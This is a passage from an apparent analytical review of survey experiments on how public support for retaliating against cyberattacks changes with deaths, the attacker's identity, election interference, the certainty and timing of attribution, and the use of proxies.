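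Some evidence also supports the means-based view. Leal and Musgrave found that people generally preferred a response in kind, but that support for escalation depended on the damage and rose nonlinearly with the perceived severity of the attack. People therefore seem to prefer answering a cyberattack with cyber weapons by default, though enough damage can lead them to support conventional force. This matches Kreps and Das's results, in which few people supported airstrikes after a bank theft and about half did after a nuclear disaster.

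### When the dead are citizens of an ally

*Public Opinion and Alliance Commitments in Cybersecurity* reports an experiment on cyberattacks against allies that found no such effect of deaths. In December 2022, researchers surveyed 1,424 Americans about a cyberattack by Russia on the United Kingdom or by China on Japan. Half of the respondents read that more than a hundred people in the allied country had died. The researchers also varied whether the scenario mentioned that the United States and the ally had promised to defend each other. Respondents rated their support for cyber retaliation and for conventional military retaliation on six-point scales.

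Deaths made no appreciable difference to support for either. A sample of this size can detect an average difference of about 0.15 points, and an effect as large as the one in Kreps and Das's experiment would be about a full point. A small sample therefore can't plausibly explain the result, which is evidence that deaths mattered much less here than in that experiment.

The researchers suggested that Americans care less about foreign deaths, but that can't fully explain the result. In *New Questions for an Old Alliance*, Guenther and Musgrave (2022) asked Americans about hypothetical Russian cyberattacks on a NATO member and found that casualties made people more willing to help.

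The wording of the questions may also have mattered. The later experiment asked whether the United States should retaliate despite the possibility of an equivalent strike against its own infrastructure or military interests. The researchers included this warning because people answering hypothetical questions tend to neglect future costs. It might have made some respondents hesitate to retaliate even after an attack that killed a hundred people. If the warning does reduce the effect of deaths, experiments without one may overstate how strongly people would react in a real crisis, when politicians and journalists would be discussing the risks. An experiment could test this by giving the warning to only half of its respondents.

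Among respondents who knew more about cybersecurity, deaths tended to reduce support for cyber retaliation. The researchers could not tell whether these respondents found a deadly cyberattack hard to believe, knowing that such attacks had hardly ever happened, or worried more about what would follow. If disbelief explains the result, all the experiments with deadly cyberattacks may be less reliable, because respondents who do not believe a scenario are not really answering the question.

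Americans were more supportive of cyber retaliation when Russia had attacked Britain than when China had attacked Japan. They were also more supportive of it when the scenario mentioned the defence commitment. Neither detail significantly changed support for conventional retaliation. The preference for a response in kind was detectable but slight, with average support of 3.37 for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional.

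### Who attacked, and what they hit

Support for retaliation also depends on who carried out the hack. Leal and Musgrave's respondents favoured harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. Because the conjoint design randomised the damage separately from the attacker, this difference cannot come from respondents assuming that states do more harm.

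People may support different responses to different attackers because of what they assume will work. A government can sanction another state or bomb a terrorist group's camp, but it would normally ask the police to arrest a lone hacker, so people could be equally angry with each attacker and still choose different responses. Or they may see a state's attack as part of a hostile policy that will continue unless someone deters it. Leal and Musgrave also reported that pressure for harsher responses to severe attacks was especially strong when the attacker was a US citizen, though they described reactions to domestic and international attacks as broadly similar. Harshness towards a citizen presumably means criminal punishment, so this result provides little evidence about support for military force.

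*Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023) tested how people label attacks. It showed 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel about seven attacks each, with the method, target, outcome, attacker and motive varied at random. People were reluctant to call attacks by individuals, hacker collectives or unknown actors "cyberterrorism", whatever the consequences. The experiment did not measure support for retaliation, but its results are consistent with Leal and Musgrave's finding that damage alone does not determine how people see a hack. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* also found that Americans gave allies suspected of an attack more benefit of the doubt than rivals.

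The target seems to matter less. In Leal and Musgrave's experiment, support for retaliation depended relatively little on the hackers' stated motive or on whether they had attacked, for example, a business, a hospital or the military. This is surprising, since many people consider attacks on hospitals especially wicked. In a POLITICO poll of five NATO countries, a majority, including 73 per cent of Canadians, agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war (Miller, Nickel and Roussi, *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war*).

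The two findings are compatible if people care about hospitals mainly because patients may die. A poll question that mentions a hospital shutdown but no death toll may lead respondents to imagine one, which is again the problem of information equivalence. A conjoint experiment states the death toll separately, so mentioning a hospital affects their answers less.

If targets matter little once people know the damage, the difference between banks and nuclear plants is less of a problem for Kreps and Das. It is still a problem because all of their fatal scenarios, and none of the others, involved radioactive contamination, which is a form of damage separate from the deaths.

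### Interference in an election

Some attacks do serious harm without killing anyone, breaking anything or costing much money. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer found that people were more inclined to call an attack cyberterrorism if it stole and published sensitive data than if it caused a physical explosion. Election interference is another such harm, and Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, studied how Americans would respond to it.

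Tomz and Weeks had respondents read about a hypothetical US presidential election in 2024. The foreign country was China, Pakistan or Turkey, chosen at random, and its preferred candidate won in every version with interference. In one group, the country only endorsed that candidate. In another, it also threatened to rethink its economic and military relations with the United States if the opponent won. A third group read that foreign agents had given the candidate's campaign $50 million, spread true or false damaging information about the opponent on social media, or hacked into voting machines to add votes. As a baseline, the last group read that a rumour of interference had turned out to be false.

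Disapproval of the foreign country rose steeply with the seriousness of its actions. When the country stayed out, 5 per cent of respondents disapproved. The following percentages add to that figure the increases reported for 2,948 respondents in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019).

| What the foreign country did | Disapproved of its behaviour |
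|---|---|
| Stayed out | 5% |
| Endorsed a candidate | 40% |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 57% |
| Spread damaging but true information | 80% |
| Spread damaging lies | 86% |
| Hacked into voting machines | 90% |
| Gave money to the campaign | 91% |

Almost the same share of people disapproved of hacking into voting machines and changing the count as disapproved of giving a campaign money, though the hacking is surely a graver attack on an election. The measure probably could not capture the difference. When nine in ten people already disapprove, a worse act can barely raise the figure, and the share who disapprove does not show how strongly they feel.

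Despite this disapproval, Americans rejected military responses, even when the interference had targeted their own party. Tomz and Weeks asked about cutting diplomatic relations, imposing economic sanctions, threatening military force and launching a military strike. People can evidently be outraged by an act without wanting to use force over it, so measuring anger or blame is a poor substitute for asking directly about retaliation.

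Tomz and Weeks concluded that electoral interference can weaken a rival without provoking the demand for retaliation that typically follows a conventional military attack. That comparison relies on other research, because none of their scenarios included a conventional attack. Their questionnaire also did not list hacking back, the response Leal and Musgrave's respondents generally preferred after a cyberattack. The results are therefore good evidence that Americans are reluctant to use military force, but weaker evidence that they would not want to retaliate at all.

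Respondents may also have held back because the harm was uncertain. In the scenario, authorities or observers had only begun to investigate whether the interference had changed the result. Respondents told that hackers had definitely reversed the outcome might have been much less restrained.

Election interference also differs from a meltdown or a bank theft because it helps some people in the country it attacks. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican but by only 26 when it endorsed the Democrat, and Republicans showed a similar double standard. People were also more likely to want retaliation when the foreign power had sided with the other party. An attacker who helps one party makes it harder for the two to agree on what happened, because the winner has little reason to accept that a foreign power helped it win. If Kreps and Das are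 right that agreement between the parties increases support for every kind of punishment, this would make that support harder to build.

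## How the certainty and timing of attribution change support for retaliation

People support retaliation for both physical attacks and hacks less when the government is unsure who was responsible or takes a long time to find out. This could explain some of the gap between responses to cyber and conventional attacks, because many people probably assume that hackers are harder to trace than bombers. How much it explains depends on how strong that assumption is and how steeply support falls as doubt grows.

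### Hidden hackers and hidden bombers

Hedgecock and Sukin investigated why Kreps and Schneider had found less support for retaliation after hacks. Earlier research had found that people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways, so hacking upsetting people less was not a sufficient explanation.

Hedgecock and Sukin ran a vignette experiment that varied the means of an attack, the damage it caused, and the certainty and timing of its attribution. Covertness, which combines the last two, had the largest effect on support for retaliation. They found no evidence for the effects-based view, because support was high whatever the scale of the attack.

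Long discovery times and uncertain attribution both reduced support for retaliation, and they did so for physical attacks too. Doubt about hacking accusations in particular, perhaps because people don't understand how investigators trace a hacker, therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. A saboteur who plants explosives in a substation and leaves no trace seems to gain some of the protection from retaliation that people usually associate with hacking, while a hacker whom the victim identifies within hours loses some of it.

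The claim that covertness matters most is harder to interpret, because the size of an effect depends on how much the researchers vary the detail in question. If every 10 points of certainty add 3 points of support, an experiment that compares 50 per cent certainty with 90 per cent will find a 12-point effect, while one that compares 80 with 90 will find a 3-point effect in the same public. Similarly, deaths could look more important than certainty if an experiment compares none with ten thousand, or less important if it compares ten with twenty. The ranking therefore depends on the scenarios that Hedgecock and Sukin wrote as well as on public opinion. It is also compatible with a smaller, separate effect of the means of attack.

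### What a delay does

Certainty and timing often go together, but investigators can be quick and unsure or slow and certain. Delay can occur in detecting an attack or in tracing it. Everyone notices a blackout at once, even if tracing it takes months. Malicious code that slowly wears out a power station's turbines might go unnoticed for a year, after which investigators might identify its source in a week.

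The railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues suggests that cooling anger can explain only a small effect of delay, because losing all the anger that the clips caused would have lowered support only slightly. If delay has a much larger effect, something else must be responsible.

Retaliation a year after an attack may look more like revenge than defence, especially if no further attacks have followed. People may also suspect that a government making an accusation so late has a political motive, or take a long investigation as a sign of a weak case. If delay makes the case seem weak, its effect is partly an effect of uncertainty. Hedgecock and Sukin's design limits this problem by varying certainty separately from timing, but respondents can still doubt a confident accusation that took a long time to arrive.

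If certainty and speed both raise support, a government that wants public backing faces a trade-off. For example, its investigators might be 60 per cent sure who was responsible after a week, 90 per cent sure after a month and 95 per cent sure after a year. Waiting about three weeks after the first week would add 30 points of certainty, while waiting another eleven months would add only 5. Support would probably be highest if the government made its accusation after about a month. To benefit from covertness, an attacker may only need to stay hidden until the public has lost interest.

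### How sure is sure enough?

For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler ran a discrete-choice experiment, in which respondents choose between options, with 2,025 Americans. Each scenario gave the certainty of attribution as a percentage, along with a proposed form of retaliation and a chance that the conflict would escalate. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and, if so, against whom. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* describes a typical question, in which intelligence sources are 70 per cent certain that China carried out a cyberattack on the United States in one scenario and 40 per cent certain that Britain did in the other.

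Stating the chance of escalation separately was a good idea because it makes respondents less likely to assume that retaliating against China would be more dangerous than retaliating against Britain. That assumption could hide a greater willingness to punish China.

Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty about who was responsible fell. Jardine, Porter and Shandler also estimated that the authorities would need to be about 60 per cent sure before the public supported an economic, diplomatic or military response, though this threshold varied with the suspect.

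#### What a 60 per cent threshold implies

A simple model of the decision helps to show what the 60 per cent means. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of punishing a guilty country and C the cost of punishing an innocent one. Retaliation is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

A threshold of 60 per cent means that people would regard punishing the wrong country as one and a half times as bad as punishing the right one is good (C = 1.5B). A threshold of 90 per cent would make it nine times as bad. If the government's estimates are accurate, it will have the wrong country in four out of ten cases in which it is 60 per cent sure. That is a high error rate for a public to accept, particularly if the response is military.

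But 60 per cent is a single threshold for very different responses. A government can lift mistaken sanctions and apologise, but it can't undo an airstrike. If using a response wrongly does as much harm as using it rightly does good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 per cent. People who reason this way should need more certainty for harsher responses. Jardine and Porter's earlier discrete-choice experiment, *Pick Your Poison* (2020), supports this, finding that uncertain attribution reduced support for the more severe options. So 60 per cent may well be too high for sanctions and too low for airstrikes.

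A threshold of 60 per cent could also reflect either a sudden jump in support at that level or a gradual rise. Suppose that each person opposes retaliation below some minimum level of certainty, and that the median minimum is 60 per cent. In one country, nearly everyone's minimum might lie between 55 and 65, while in another the minimums might be spread evenly from 20 to 100. Both countries have a threshold of 60, but if investigators became 90 per cent sure instead of 70, almost nobody in the first would change their mind, while a quarter of people in the second would. An attacker could avoid nearly all support for retaliation in the first country by keeping investigators less than 55 per cent sure, whereas in the second any extra doubt would reduce support.

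#### Does doubt keep the peace?

Jardine and Porter concluded that uncertainty about the attacker has paradoxical effects. It weakens deterrence, because attackers expect to escape punishment, but it also helps limit escalation, because the public in the attacked country is less eager for severe retaliation.

Doubt about who carried out an attack could make each attack less likely to escalate without making the world safer overall, because it could also encourage more attacks. If doubt halved the share of attacks that escalate but doubled the number of attacks, just as many conflicts would escalate, and victims would suffer twice as many attacks. A survey of the victim's public can help estimate the share that escalate, but not the number of extra attacks, which depends on the attackers. Better attribution therefore may not stabilise every crisis, but that isn't a reason to prefer poor attribution.

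### Allies and rivals under suspicion

Even at the same stated level of certainty, support for retaliation depends on who the suspect is. Georgia Tech quotes Shandler's example that people lean more towards retaliation if the government is 50 per cent sure that China was behind an attack than if it is 50 per cent sure that England was. Jardine, Porter and Shandler described allies as having a reservoir of goodwill that amplifies the effect of uncertainty. When the evidence is weak, people are especially reluctant to punish an ally, and they give a rival the benefit of the doubt less often.

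The difference may come from people's beliefs about how likely each country is to carry out such an attack. Suppose a respondent reads that the government is 50 per cent sure who was responsible, takes this as even odds, and then adjusts for those beliefs. Multiplying the odds by three for China would make them 75 per cent sure, while dividing the odds by three for Britain would make them 25 per cent sure. If they required at least 60 per cent certainty for every country, they would support retaliation against China but not against Britain.

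Respondents who adjust the government's figure because China is a rival or Britain an ally may be counting the same information twice. Intelligence officers also know which countries are rivals and allies, and may have taken this into account when they arrived at 50 per cent. The adjustment would be sensible if the figure came only from technical evidence such as the code.

The difference may instead come from what people care about. Wrongly punishing Britain would damage a valuable alliance, so C in the formula is larger for Britain than for China. With the same B and a larger C, people would demand more certainty for Britain even if they believed the official figure. This explanation also predicts that the gap between allies and rivals will grow as certainty falls, because a larger C matters more when a mistake is more likely. The finding that uncertainty matters more for allies therefore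 doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. Asking respondents how likely they think it is that the suspect is guilty would help a great deal.

If people misjudge the evidence against a rival, a government could correct them by explaining that its estimate already accounts for the rivalry. But better explanations won't make a difference if people simply care less about wronging a rival.

Either way, the lower standard for rivals means that a third country can attack and frame the victim's main rival with less convincing clues than it would need to frame an ally. It may then escape punishment and set two of its competitors against each other. The public's prior suspicions make this deception easier, but the government would still have to believe it, or at least be willing to act on weak evidence.

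Whether a suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. The certainty required to support retaliation thus varies by party as well as by suspect, and Republicans and Democrats could disagree about whether the same intelligence estimate is strong enough.

### Believing the accusation

In these experiments, the researchers tell respondents how sure the government is about who carried out the attack. In a real case, people have to decide whether to believe the government, and they might be much less sure than the officials who have seen the evidence.

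Governments often can't close that gap by publishing what they know, so a government might be 95 per cent sure who attacked it and still fail to persuade half its citizens. Sukin and Hedgecock pointed out that a full public case could draw attention to unrepaired weaknesses in software or reveal methods of detection that are better kept secret. They also noted that hackers often plant false clues about their identity, which might make even experts sceptical of an attribution.

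An accusation may be more convincing if someone other than the government confirms it. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two survey experiments on how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affect Americans' confidence in an attribution and their support for retribution. Responses were polarised, particularly over how much of a threat Russia poses in cyberspace. The researchers wanted to know whether these responses were sincere or partisan cheerleading, in which people give the answer that favours their party without necessarily believing it.

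The distinction matters for predicting a response to an attack. Suppose 30 per cent of people tell a pollster they doubt an accusation against Russia. If they mean it, they will probably oppose airstrikes. If they are only supporting their side, some might quickly rally behind the government after a serious attack, or when their party's leaders accept the evidence. Kreps and Das found higher support when both parties backed the intelligence assessment, which is compatible with both sincere doubt and party loyalty. People may have taken the agreement as evidence of guilt, or as permission to say what they already thought.

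People can also doubt whether an attack happened at all. According to Georgia Tech, news reports of a major cyberattack on a water plant in Florida turned out to concern an employee's mistake. A computer system might fail because of a hack, a faulty update or someone pressing the wrong button, whereas a bombed power station is much less likely to have an innocent explanation. So even people who are sure which country would have been responsible for a hack may doubt that there was one. An experiment that tells participants only how certain the government is about the culprit doesn't resolve that doubt.

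### "Probably" and "almost certainly"

The finding that support falls with certainty seems to conflict with Kreps and Das's result that "almost certainly" drew about as much support for retaliation as "probably". With about 1,000 people in each group, they could have missed an effect of up to about 4 points on support for airstrikes, but not a large one.

The two experiments' results might conflict because they covered different ranges of certainty. If respondents took "probably" to mean 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" to mean 95 to 99 per cent, as American intelligence agencies do, nearly all of both ranges was above the 60 per cent threshold. The threshold was probably lower for Russia, which most Americans regard as a rival. Changing "probably" to "almost certainly" would then affect only people whose minimum certainty was between about 68 and 97 per cent, the midpoints of the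 two ranges. Jardine, Porter and Shandler's scenarios went at least as low as 40 per cent, where many more people would object.

This explanation works only if few people have such high minimums. In the imaginary country whose citizens' minimums are spread evenly from 20 to 100, raising certainty from 68 to 97 per cent would win over more than a third of people. Even if half of them would never support airstrikes, the effect would be about 18 points, which Kreps and Das would almost certainly have detected. If respondents understood the phrases correctly, then most Americans who would ever support airstrikes against Russia were already prepared to do so at "probably", which is possible.

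It seems more likely that many respondents didn't distinguish between "probably" and "almost certainly", as Kreps and Das suspected. An ordinary reader would take both to mean that Russia did it. Kreps and Das also raised the possibility that some respondents took "almost certainly" to mean a lower probability than officials intend. The word "almost" may even prompt doubts that "probably" does not.

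Kreps and Das also asked whether the government should gather more information before responding, and the phrases made no appreciable difference there either. Respondents who understood that "probably" left a substantial chance of error should have been keener to investigate further, so this result supports the idea that people overlooked the distinction. It isn't conclusive, because nearly everyone may favour gathering more information whichever phrase they read.

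The format of the questions probably matters too. Each of Kreps and Das's respondents saw only one phrase, in a story about nuclear meltdowns or bank thefts. In the discrete-choice experiment, people could see 70 per cent next to 40 per cent, which made the numbers easy to compare and suggested that the difference was important. Someone who sees only one version may pay more attention to the meltdown. After a real attack, the public usually hears one assessment at a time, often in words, as Kreps and Das's respondents did. The discrete-choice results may therefore exaggerate how much attention people would pay to certainty in a crisis, while Kreps and Das's results may understate how much people care about certainty once they understand it.

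A researcher could test these explanations fairly cheaply by giving respondents otherwise identical scenarios that describe the suspect's guilt as "probable", "almost certain", 68 per cent likely or 97 per cent likely, and then asking how likely they think it is that the suspect is guilty. If support for retaliation is higher at 97 per cent than at 68 but the same for both phrases, the phrases are failing to convey the difference in certainty. If neither pair differs, 68 per cent is certain enough for most people. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest conclusion is that people care about doubt when they notice it, and that intelligence agencies' standard phrases convey it poorly.

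### Why scale mattered in some experiments

Hedgecock and Sukin found that the scale of an attack made little difference. This also seems to conflict with Leal and Musgrave's experiment. The World (2022) reported that the retaliation people supported in that experiment depended a great deal on the harm the attack caused.

Part of the answer is that "scale" can mean either the kind of harm, such as deaths rather than stolen money, or the amount of the same harm, such as a theft of $30 billion rather than $3 billion. The large effects come mainly from comparisons between kinds of harm. In Kreps and Das's experiment, making the same kind of attack ten times larger had little effect. Leal and Musgrave found a nonlinear relationship, so support for retaliation could still be similar after two attacks of very different sizes.

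Results also depend on whether a survey asks if people want to retaliate or how harshly they want to do so. If most people already want some retaliation after a fairly small attack, a larger attack can't increase that share much. Suppose that 80 per cent of people want to retaliate after an attack that does modest damage and 84 per cent after one that does severe damage. The amount of damage would seem to matter little, even if people wanted sanctions after the modest attack and airstrikes after the severe one. A question about harshness would reveal that difference. Kreps and Das's results for sanctions and airstrikes fit this pattern.

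High overall support also makes it easier to find a large effect of covertness than of damage. When most people are already willing to retaliate, doubt can reduce support by a lot but extra damage can't raise it by much. In the example above, uncertain attribution could lower support from 80 per cent to 50, a 30-point effect, whereas severe damage could add at most 20 points. On a question about airstrikes, which few people would support after a modest attack, severe damage could raise support by much more. Hedgecock and Sukin's results are therefore good evidence against the view that the public's willingness to retaliate rises steadily with damage, but much weaker evidence that damage doesn't affect how harsh a response people want.

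People may need to be sure enough about the culprit before they will punish anyone, and the damage may then influence how severe they want the punishment to be. Certainty also affects severity, since Jardine and Porter found that doubt reduces support for severe responses the most. After a deadly but untraceable attack, people might want a harsh punishment in principle but refuse to support it against any particular country.

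### How much of the cyber gap is doubt about the attacker?

Covertness can explain Kreps and Schneider's 13-point gap in support for airstrikes only if respondents assumed that the hackers were harder or slower to identify, which would violate information equivalence.

If the effects of certainty add up in a simple way, the gap has two parts:

gap = direct effect of the means + s × d.

Here d is how much less certain respondents assume the government is after a hack than after the other attack, and s is how many points support rises with each point of certainty. The following table gives the second part, s × d, with values of d in the columns.

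| Support gained per point of certainty | 10 points less sure | 20 points less sure | 40 points less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 3 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 6 points | 12 points | 24 points |

The top row uses Kreps and Das's result. If the true difference in support for airstrikes between "probably" and "almost certainly" was no more than about 4 points, and the phrases differ by about 29 points of certainty, each extra point of certainty raised support by at most 0.14 points. If respondents assumed that the government was 90 per cent sure who had bombed it but only 70 per cent sure who had hacked it, that difference in certainty would explain less than 3 points of the 13-point gap, or about a fifth.

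But if respondents misunderstood the phrases, that calculation is of little use, and the true value could be much higher. The bottom row corresponds roughly to a public in which half of people would never support airstrikes and the rest have minimums spread evenly from 20 to 100 per cent. With such a public, the same 20 points of doubt would explain almost the whole gap. We therefore can't tell from the existing figures whether covertness is a minor cause of the gap or the main one.

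In Kreps and Schneider's experiment, d may well have been fairly small. Respondents who were asked whether to launch airstrikes in response to an attack might reasonably have concluded that the government had already identified the attacker, since the question would otherwise make little sense. They could still have worried about a mistake, but probably not as much as they would after a real hack with no obvious culprit.

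On the other hand, the table leaves out both the timing of attribution and doubt about whether an attack took place. Respondents may have assumed that the government took longer to trace the hackers, and Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that this delay alone would reduce support. Including both factors would increase the share of the gap that covertness explains.

Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment addresses the problem more directly, because they could compare cyber and physical attacks with the same stated certainty and timing of attribution. Any difference in support that remains in such a comparison is a better estimate of the direct effect of the means of attack than the 13-point gap. Covertness had the largest effect in their experiment and reduced support after both kinds of attack, so it is a strong candidate for explaining at least part of the gap. That doesn't show that it explains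 the gap, however, because it would do so only if cyber attacks were covert more often than physical ones, or if covertness reduced support more after cyber attacks.

Respondents given the same information about attribution may still be less sure who was responsible for a hack than for a bombing. Someone who reads that the government is "highly confident" about the source of a hack may remember that hackers can imitate one another. Sukin and Hedgecock argued that attackers can exploit the public's poor understanding of hacking to raise doubts about a victim's accusations. If respondents do have more doubts after a hack, the direct effect of the means of attack will look larger than it is.

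The opposite problem arises with covert physical attacks. People know that radar can track aircraft and that missiles have a launch site, so a bombing that nobody can trace for months seems strange. Respondents may instead imagine something more plausible, such as agents with explosives or traitors inside the plant, and so judge a different kind of physical attack. Or they may decide that their government knows more than it admits, which makes them more certain of the attacker's identity than the researchers intended.

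Researchers can check for these problems by asking respondents, after they read the scenario, how likely it is that the named country was responsible and how long they think the investigation took. If people give the same answers for hacks and bombings but still support less retaliation after hacks, covertness can't be the reason. If they are less sure after hacks, the difference can go into the formula as d. It would be best to specify attribution in some scenarios and leave it unspecified in others. The unspecified scenarios would show what people assume about attribution when they read the word "cyberattack", and the others would show how much of the gap in support disappears when attribution is stated.

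## Attacks through proxies and other deniable means

A state can more easily deny responsibility for an attack if it uses a proxy (a group that attacks on its behalf or with its support) or a method that few outsiders understand, such as hacking. In the experiments so far, the use of a proxy has not reduced support for a forceful response, but it may greatly reduce support for aiming that response at the sponsoring state.

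### An attack on American soldiers in Somalia

The most detailed evidence comes from future army officers, not the general public. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which teaches its students about cyber operations and escalation. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians and more often male and Republican. In this sample, 61.5 per cent believed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed. Ordinary Americans would probably support military action at different rates, and they might distinguish less sharply between a state and its proxy because they lack the cadets' training. The partisan skew may matter less, since the cadets' political party made no detectable difference to whether they wanted to escalate.

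Each cadet read that a small American force was in Somalia to help local units fight piracy and terrorism. An attacker had crossed the Somali border and engaged the Americans in a coastal city, causing casualties to four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. In military usage, casualties include the wounded, so cadets may have pictured different numbers of deaths. The researchers varied whether the attack was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. About 120 cadets read each of the six versions.

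Fifty-eight per cent of the cadets who read about the group with no stated sponsor still guessed that some state was behind it, and they named Iran most often.

Parts of the scenario are hard to picture, since hackers don't need to cross a border and few cyberattacks could injure a dozen people in one city. Iranian troops in Somalia, well over a thousand kilometres from home, would also suggest a much larger war than a band of insurgents would. So although every version had the same casualties, the experiment probably lacks information equivalence.

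The cadets then chose the response they most preferred. They could pick an armed operation, a cyber operation or sanctions, and aim any of these at a state or at insurgents. They could also choose to denounce the attack or do nothing.

### More escalation, but less intense retaliation

Sukin and Hedgecock measured the likelihood of escalation (how often people choose to escalate) separately from the intensity of retaliation (how severe the response is in absolute terms). On a ten-rung ladder of severity, a victim that answers a rung-two attack with a rung-four attack has escalated, but its response is still far less severe than that of a victim that answers a rung-nine attack with a rung-eight attack.

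Earlier scholars disagreed about whether deniable attacks encourage or discourage escalation. Punishing a proxy does its sponsor little harm, so a victim that wants to deter further attacks may feel it has to hit the sponsor. But if the sponsor denies involvement, the victim may look like the aggressor for hitting it. Sukin and Hedgecock proposed that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense. They reasoned that such attacks sit low on the escalation ladder, where another step up carries little risk, and that states rarely escalate by many steps at once.

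To test this, they counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force or from a proxy to a state, even if it was milder in the other respect. Hacking Iran after an armed attack by its proxy therefore counts as escalation, even though hacking is milder than armed force. A response that matched the attack in both respects was proportional, and anything milder, including sanctions, was de-escalation.

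By this measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. They also escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5 per cent) than after attacks by the Iranian army (13.5 per cent). Both results fit the prediction that deniable attacks make escalation more likely.

The pattern reversed for the most intense response option, an armed attack on a state. When Iran's army had attacked, 27 per cent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with only 7 per cent when the attacker was a group with known ties to Iran.

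### How much of the escalation comes from the coding?

The lower an attack is on the escalation ladder, the more of the possible responses count as escalation. If Iran's army attacks with conventional weapons, none of them do, because even an armed attack on Iran only matches what Iran did. If a proxy hacks the Americans, hacking Iran and any armed response both count as escalation. Even cadets who chose at random would therefore appear to escalate more after deniable attacks.

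Sukin and Hedgecock recognised this problem and calculated what random choices would produce. The table below shows their figures for the sponsored group, and figures for Iran's army that follow from their coding rules. Nobody could escalate after the army's armed attack, so all the escalation against the army must have followed its cyberattack. With groups of equal size, an average of 13.5 per cent means about 27 per cent after the cyberattack.

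| Attack | Escalation if cadets chose at random | Escalation among actual cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by the sponsored group | 43% | 54% |
| Armed attack by the sponsored group | 29% | 9% |
| Cyberattack by Iran's army | 29% | about 27% |
| Armed attack by Iran's army | 0% | 0% |

The article lists eight responses, but its benchmarks of 29 and 43 per cent are two sevenths and three sevenths, and its scale of intensity also has seven levels. The most likely explanation is that two of the non-military options were counted as one. With eight options, the benchmarks for the sponsored group would be about 38 and 25 per cent instead of 43 and 29. Cadets would still have escalated more often than chance after the cyberattack and less often than chance after the armed attack.

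Cadets evidently weren't choosing at random. When the attacker was the sponsored group, random choice would have made escalation 14 percentage points more common after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, but the actual difference was 45 points. The evidence that using a proxy affected escalation is weaker. Averaged over both kinds of attack, random choice would have made escalation about 21 points more common against the sponsored group than against the army. The actual difference was about 18 points, so coding alone could have produced all of it.

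But people don't choose military responses at random, so beating the random benchmark doesn't prove much. A better baseline is a group of cadets who give the same answers whatever the attack. If a cadet always wants armed action against the insurgents, the same choice counts as de-escalation after an armed attack by Iran's army, as a proportional response after an armed attack by the insurgents, and as escalation after a cyberattack by either.

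This baseline can be calculated for the sponsored group from the published figures. After the group's armed attack, 9 per cent of cadets chose to escalate by attacking Iran by armed or cyber means, and another 48 per cent chose a proportional response, armed action against the group. After a cyberattack by the same group, all of these responses would count as escalation. If cadets had reacted to the cyberattack exactly as they did to the armed attack, 57 per cent would therefore have escalated (9 plus 48). The actual figure was 54 per cent, and with about 120 respondents in each condition, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

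Escalation rose from 9 to 54 per cent because the attack started lower on the escalation ladder, and there is no sign that cadets wanted a harsher response to the cyberattack. Sukin and Hedgecock reasonably argued that the limited room at the top of the ladder is a real feature of such decisions as well as a measurement problem. A state that hacks through a proxy, hoping the victim will only hack the proxy back, should expect cadets like these to want a stronger response about half the time. But the result is no evidence that the state would have done better by attacking openly.

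#### Crossing between cyber and armed force

About a third of cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with armed force, while only 12 per cent wanted to answer an armed attack with a cyber operation. Few cadets, then, saw cyber operations as a way to de-escalate an armed conflict. Sukin and Hedgecock concluded that the preference for responding in kind was moderate and fell short of a true firebreak.

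Their estimates imply that roughly 60 per cent of cadets chose armed force after an armed attack. That makes the gap between the two kinds of attack about 27 points, roughly twice the 13 points that Kreps and Schneider found for airstrikes. The question format probably explains some of the difference. Cadets who chose a cyber operation could not also choose an armed one, even if they thought both were justified. Kreps and Schneider reported how many people were willing to use airstrikes, which could include people who preferred another response.

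### The proxy becomes the target

The fall in support for an armed attack on Iran, from 27 to 7 per cent, doesn't depend on how escalation is defined, because the response is the same in both cases. It is also too large to be due to chance. After adjusting for cadets' demographics and attitudes, Sukin and Hedgecock estimate the fall at about 21 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

Doubt about Iran's links to the group can't explain much of it, since 71 per cent of the cadets who read about the sponsored group thought those ties were strong. They may instead have doubted that Iran ordered this particular attack, because a sponsor can arm and pay a group without controlling everything it does. Cadets may also have thought that sponsoring an attack is less serious than carrying one out. Or they may have preferred to punish the group that had attacked the soldiers, which was also a much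 safer target than Iran.

The cadets' written explanations suggest that they were mostly concerned with safety and proportion. One thought that an attack on Iran "would cause way too much conflict in the long run". Another expected that the sponsor would not care enough about the insurgents to defend them. A third knew that Iran backed the group but thought the United States could not prove it and would appear to be in the wrong. This third answer is the clearest example of deniability, and Sukin and Hedgecock found such answers relatively rare.

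The researchers described deterrence as the framework for the cadets' reasoning, but their count of the words cadets used only partly supports this. Words beginning with "proport", such as "proportional", appeared 89 times, while those beginning with "deter" appeared 18 times. People can describe deterrence without using the word, for instance by writing about sending a message. Still, many cadets seem to have been asking what response would fit the attack rather than what would prevent the next one. Someone who wants a fitting response has less reason to retaliate against the sponsor.

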